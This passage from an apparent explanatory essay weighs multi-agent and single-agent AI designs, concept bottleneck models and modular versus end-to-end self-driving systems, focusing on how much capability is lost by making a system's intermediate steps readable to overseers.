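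In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked their work. These figures, estimated from records of the agents' runs, reflect the extra work caused by coordination failures rather than the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, centralised agents on about 54%, and a single agent on 53%. Error amplification didn't significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures.

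Central checking recovered most of the performance that independent agents lost, but on average the team still did no better than one agent. The team also took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. An overseer may still value the orchestrator because it provides a single place to read and stop the work, but that benefit requires the extra turns.

### Reconciling the two studies

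Tran and Kiela found little or no advantage from multiple agents, whereas Kim and colleagues found a very large one on financial analysis. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on how to compare such systems fairly, helps explain the difference. Tran and Kiela held thinking tokens constant. PACE classifies Kim and colleagues as having enforced a shared limit on iterations, although they also report matching reasoning tokens. Systems held to the same limit on one resource can still differ in others, such as total tokens, money and time.

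The evidence available to the agents also differed between the studies. Tran and Kiela's agents all worked from the same question without tools, while Kim and colleagues' financial-analyst agents could each search different sources. PACE includes a proof that messages between agents can't add information if every agent starts with the same information and has no outside source. It also lists parallel retrieval among the few cases where multi-agent systems tend to help.

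Many other reported gains come from a weak comparison. In one study that PACE re-examines, a debate among five agents answered 71.5% of questions correctly, more than a single run (67.0%) but less than a simple vote over five separate answers (74.7%). Across five studies that allowed this check, 123 multi-agent results beat a single run, but 53 of those were no longer ahead when the single agent could also take repeated samples.

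Across the wider set of nine studies, multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below single agents given repeated samples or a matched budget. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this figure doesn't describe multi-agent systems in general. PACE also used only 18 of Kim and colleagues' results, from the software and command-line benchmarks, so its averages leave out financial analysis and PlanCraft. PACE explains why the two studies can both be right, but it doesn't re-estimate the 80.8% gain under a stricter comparison.

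PACE's experiment shows that messages can fail badly when the evidence is divided. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, had to choose between four candidates. They all saw criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the criteria that favoured the right one. One copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies with divided evidence chose correctly 18.2% of the time after a debate, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the criteria that it alone had been given. PACE cites a similar gap in another study, which tested 15 models. Accuracy there was 80.7% for a single agent with complete information and 30.1% for groups that had to pool it.

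These agents were in the same position as the ticket planner that never mentions the bicycle. A designer may have no choice if the evidence starts out in different places, but dividing evidence that one model could have read creates the same risk unnecessarily. *CooperBench* (2026) also found that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

### How far this applies to cognitive modules

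All of these studies divide work among agents, which only partly tests dividing a system into cognitive modules. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent if one language model controls it in one loop, even if it also uses tools and reflects on its own work. A ticket assistant with a separate memory and a written plan could therefore count as a single agent. Kim and colleagues show that multiple agents often interfere with each other, but they don't show that such an assistant would do better without its memory or plan.

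Some of these drawbacks also apply to explicit modules. The information-loss proof covers any later step that sees only an earlier step's record, whether or not the steps are called agents. PACE classifies Tran and Kiela's Sequential design as one agent thinking in stages, because each call continues the same line of work. That design's deficit of three to four points is probably the closest of these results to a measure of the capability lost by turning a chain of thought into separate written steps. The drawbacks of debate and negotiation are less relevant, since a selector that receives a deadline doesn't need to negotiate it with the planner.

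Other evidence suggests that explicit modules can improve capability. An agent succeeded at household tasks much more often when code enforced its plan than when the plan was in its prompt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, cites SWE-agent, whose designers found that the commands and feedback a coding agent receives can materially change its results even when the underlying model stays the same. A modular system can therefore perform poorly because its interface is badly designed rather than because it is modular. A direct test would compare an assistant that has a separate planner, memory and selector with one that does everything in a single context, using the same model, tools and token budget for both. None of these studies ran that comparison.

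The same caution applies to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A very large team of agents can evidently solve an extremely hard problem. But there was no matched single agent for comparison, and the agents may have shared the work without specialising in different mental functions. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a proof checker can reject a wrong attempt before other agents build on it.

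### What a concept bottleneck costs

Concept bottleneck models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train a similar network with and without the readable layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison. On photographs of 200 bird species, with the full list of 112 concepts, a bottleneck model trained as a whole was two to three percentage points less accurate than an unrestricted network. When its two stages were trained separately, the gap was six to seven points. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the unrestricted network, probably because the concepts came from features radiologists already use to grade the disease.

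Joint training may do better partly because of leakage, which separate training discourages. An incomplete list of concepts reduces performance far more. With only 22 of the bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's model without leakage fell almost 26 points behind the one with unnamed numbers.

Language models make the problem harder, since nobody can list every concept that might affect the next word of an arbitrary text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built language models that use named concepts. Their models came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, and sometimes matched it, at classifying text, where a short list of concepts can cover most of what matters. Their models for generating text also have unnamed units, which were trained to carry as little information about the named concepts as possible.

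Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, makes a similar compromise on a larger scale. It combines concepts that people have named, concepts it discovered in training, and a remainder that belongs to neither group. Guide Labs reports that it performs comparably to models trained with considerably more computation. Those models differ in data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the loss of capability caused by the bottleneck. It does suggest that the loss needn't be prohibitive if the design lets some information pass through unnamed components. An overseer then has to find out how much each answer depended on those components.

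### Why self-driving developers changed course

Self-driving cars offer the longest commercial experience with this trade-off. Their traditional design is a chain of modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. In a review of the field, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) says this design makes faults easier to trace and lets engineers replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The Tempe investigation benefited from a record that made faults easier to trace.

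Kapse also explains why the design limits performance. A perception module typically represents each object as a box with a label, such as "pedestrian", and omits the surrounding scene. A planner that receives only the box can't determine whether the person is looking at the car or at a phone, although the camera image may show it. Mistakes also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path. Engineers have to maintain the connections between modules too, and different traffic situations may require different connections.

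Training the whole system together addresses the first two problems. If the planner chooses a bad path, training can adjust the perception part to pass on whatever information would have helped, even if no engineer has a name for it. In 1989, a small network called ALVINN was already steering a vehicle directly from camera and laser data. This approach became commercially attractive once companies had enough driving data and computing power, much as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. In version 12 of its driving software, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a network trained end to end on video.

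Many developers kept readable intermediate outputs when they made this change. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) introduced UniAD, an influential research system that still tracks objects, maps the road, forecasts how others will move and predicts which areas they will occupy. Its parts train together and pass each other vectors, which contain more information than the boxes and paths a person can read. Waymo has described a similar compromise for its robotaxis, in which learned vectors connect the parts while explicit objects and road features remain available for safety checks.

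UniAD provides some evidence that these outputs can help performance as well as inspection. Its planner performed better when the network was also trained to forecast motion and occupancy. But the test compared planned paths with recordings of human driving, so the car's choices never affected what happened next. In a 2023 competition where simulated traffic reacted to the car, a planner built mostly from hand-written rules beat the learned planners. That result favours explicit planning, but the competition gave every planner an accurate list of nearby objects, so it didn't test what a car loses when its perception module reduces a scene to boxes.

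Better comparisons are scarce. Kapse notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks for comparing the two approaches fairly, and the review tests its own method for choosing an architecture only by whether it agrees with what designers built, not by whether they chose well. Crash rates on public roads don't isolate the effect of architecture either, because companies use different sensors and maps and drive in different places. The industry's move shows that developers expect jointly trained systems to drive better, which is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

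The intermediate outputs that remain also reveal less about the planner's behavior than they did in the older stacks. In a strict chain, the planner receives information about a pedestrian only through the bounding box, so correcting the box corrects the planner's information. If the planner also receives vectors, the correction may have no effect, so an engineer would need to test whether changing the box changes the car's path.
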